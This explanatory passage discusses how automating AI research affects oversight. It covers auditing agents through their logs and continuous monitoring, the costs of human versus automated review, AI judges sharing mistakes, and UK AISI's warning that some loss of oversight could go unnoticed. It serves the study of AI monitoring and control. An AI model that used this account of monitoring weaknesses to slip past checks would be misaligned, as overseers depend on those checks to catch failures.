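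*Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives reasons why automating AI research could make oversight easier. AI agents leave detailed logs, written reasoning and activations, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. They can also be monitored continuously, which employees would find unacceptable. Automated tools might check work better or more cheaply than people do, and automating routine research would leave people more time for oversight.

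The published costs of human review support the critics, because experts' available hours have not grown with models' abilities. The optimists have better evidence for automated review, where classifiers have done well at least on well-defined dangers. But a company that moves from human to automated review becomes more exposed to the circular dependence, which is a practical concern because there is evidence that AI judges share mistakes.

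Better records could settle some of these disputes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations since November 2023 and finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. Nobody keeps a regular record of many of the properties that oversight relies on, so UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues want developers to state which of these properties their safety claims depend on, measure them as models change, and forecast how long they will last.
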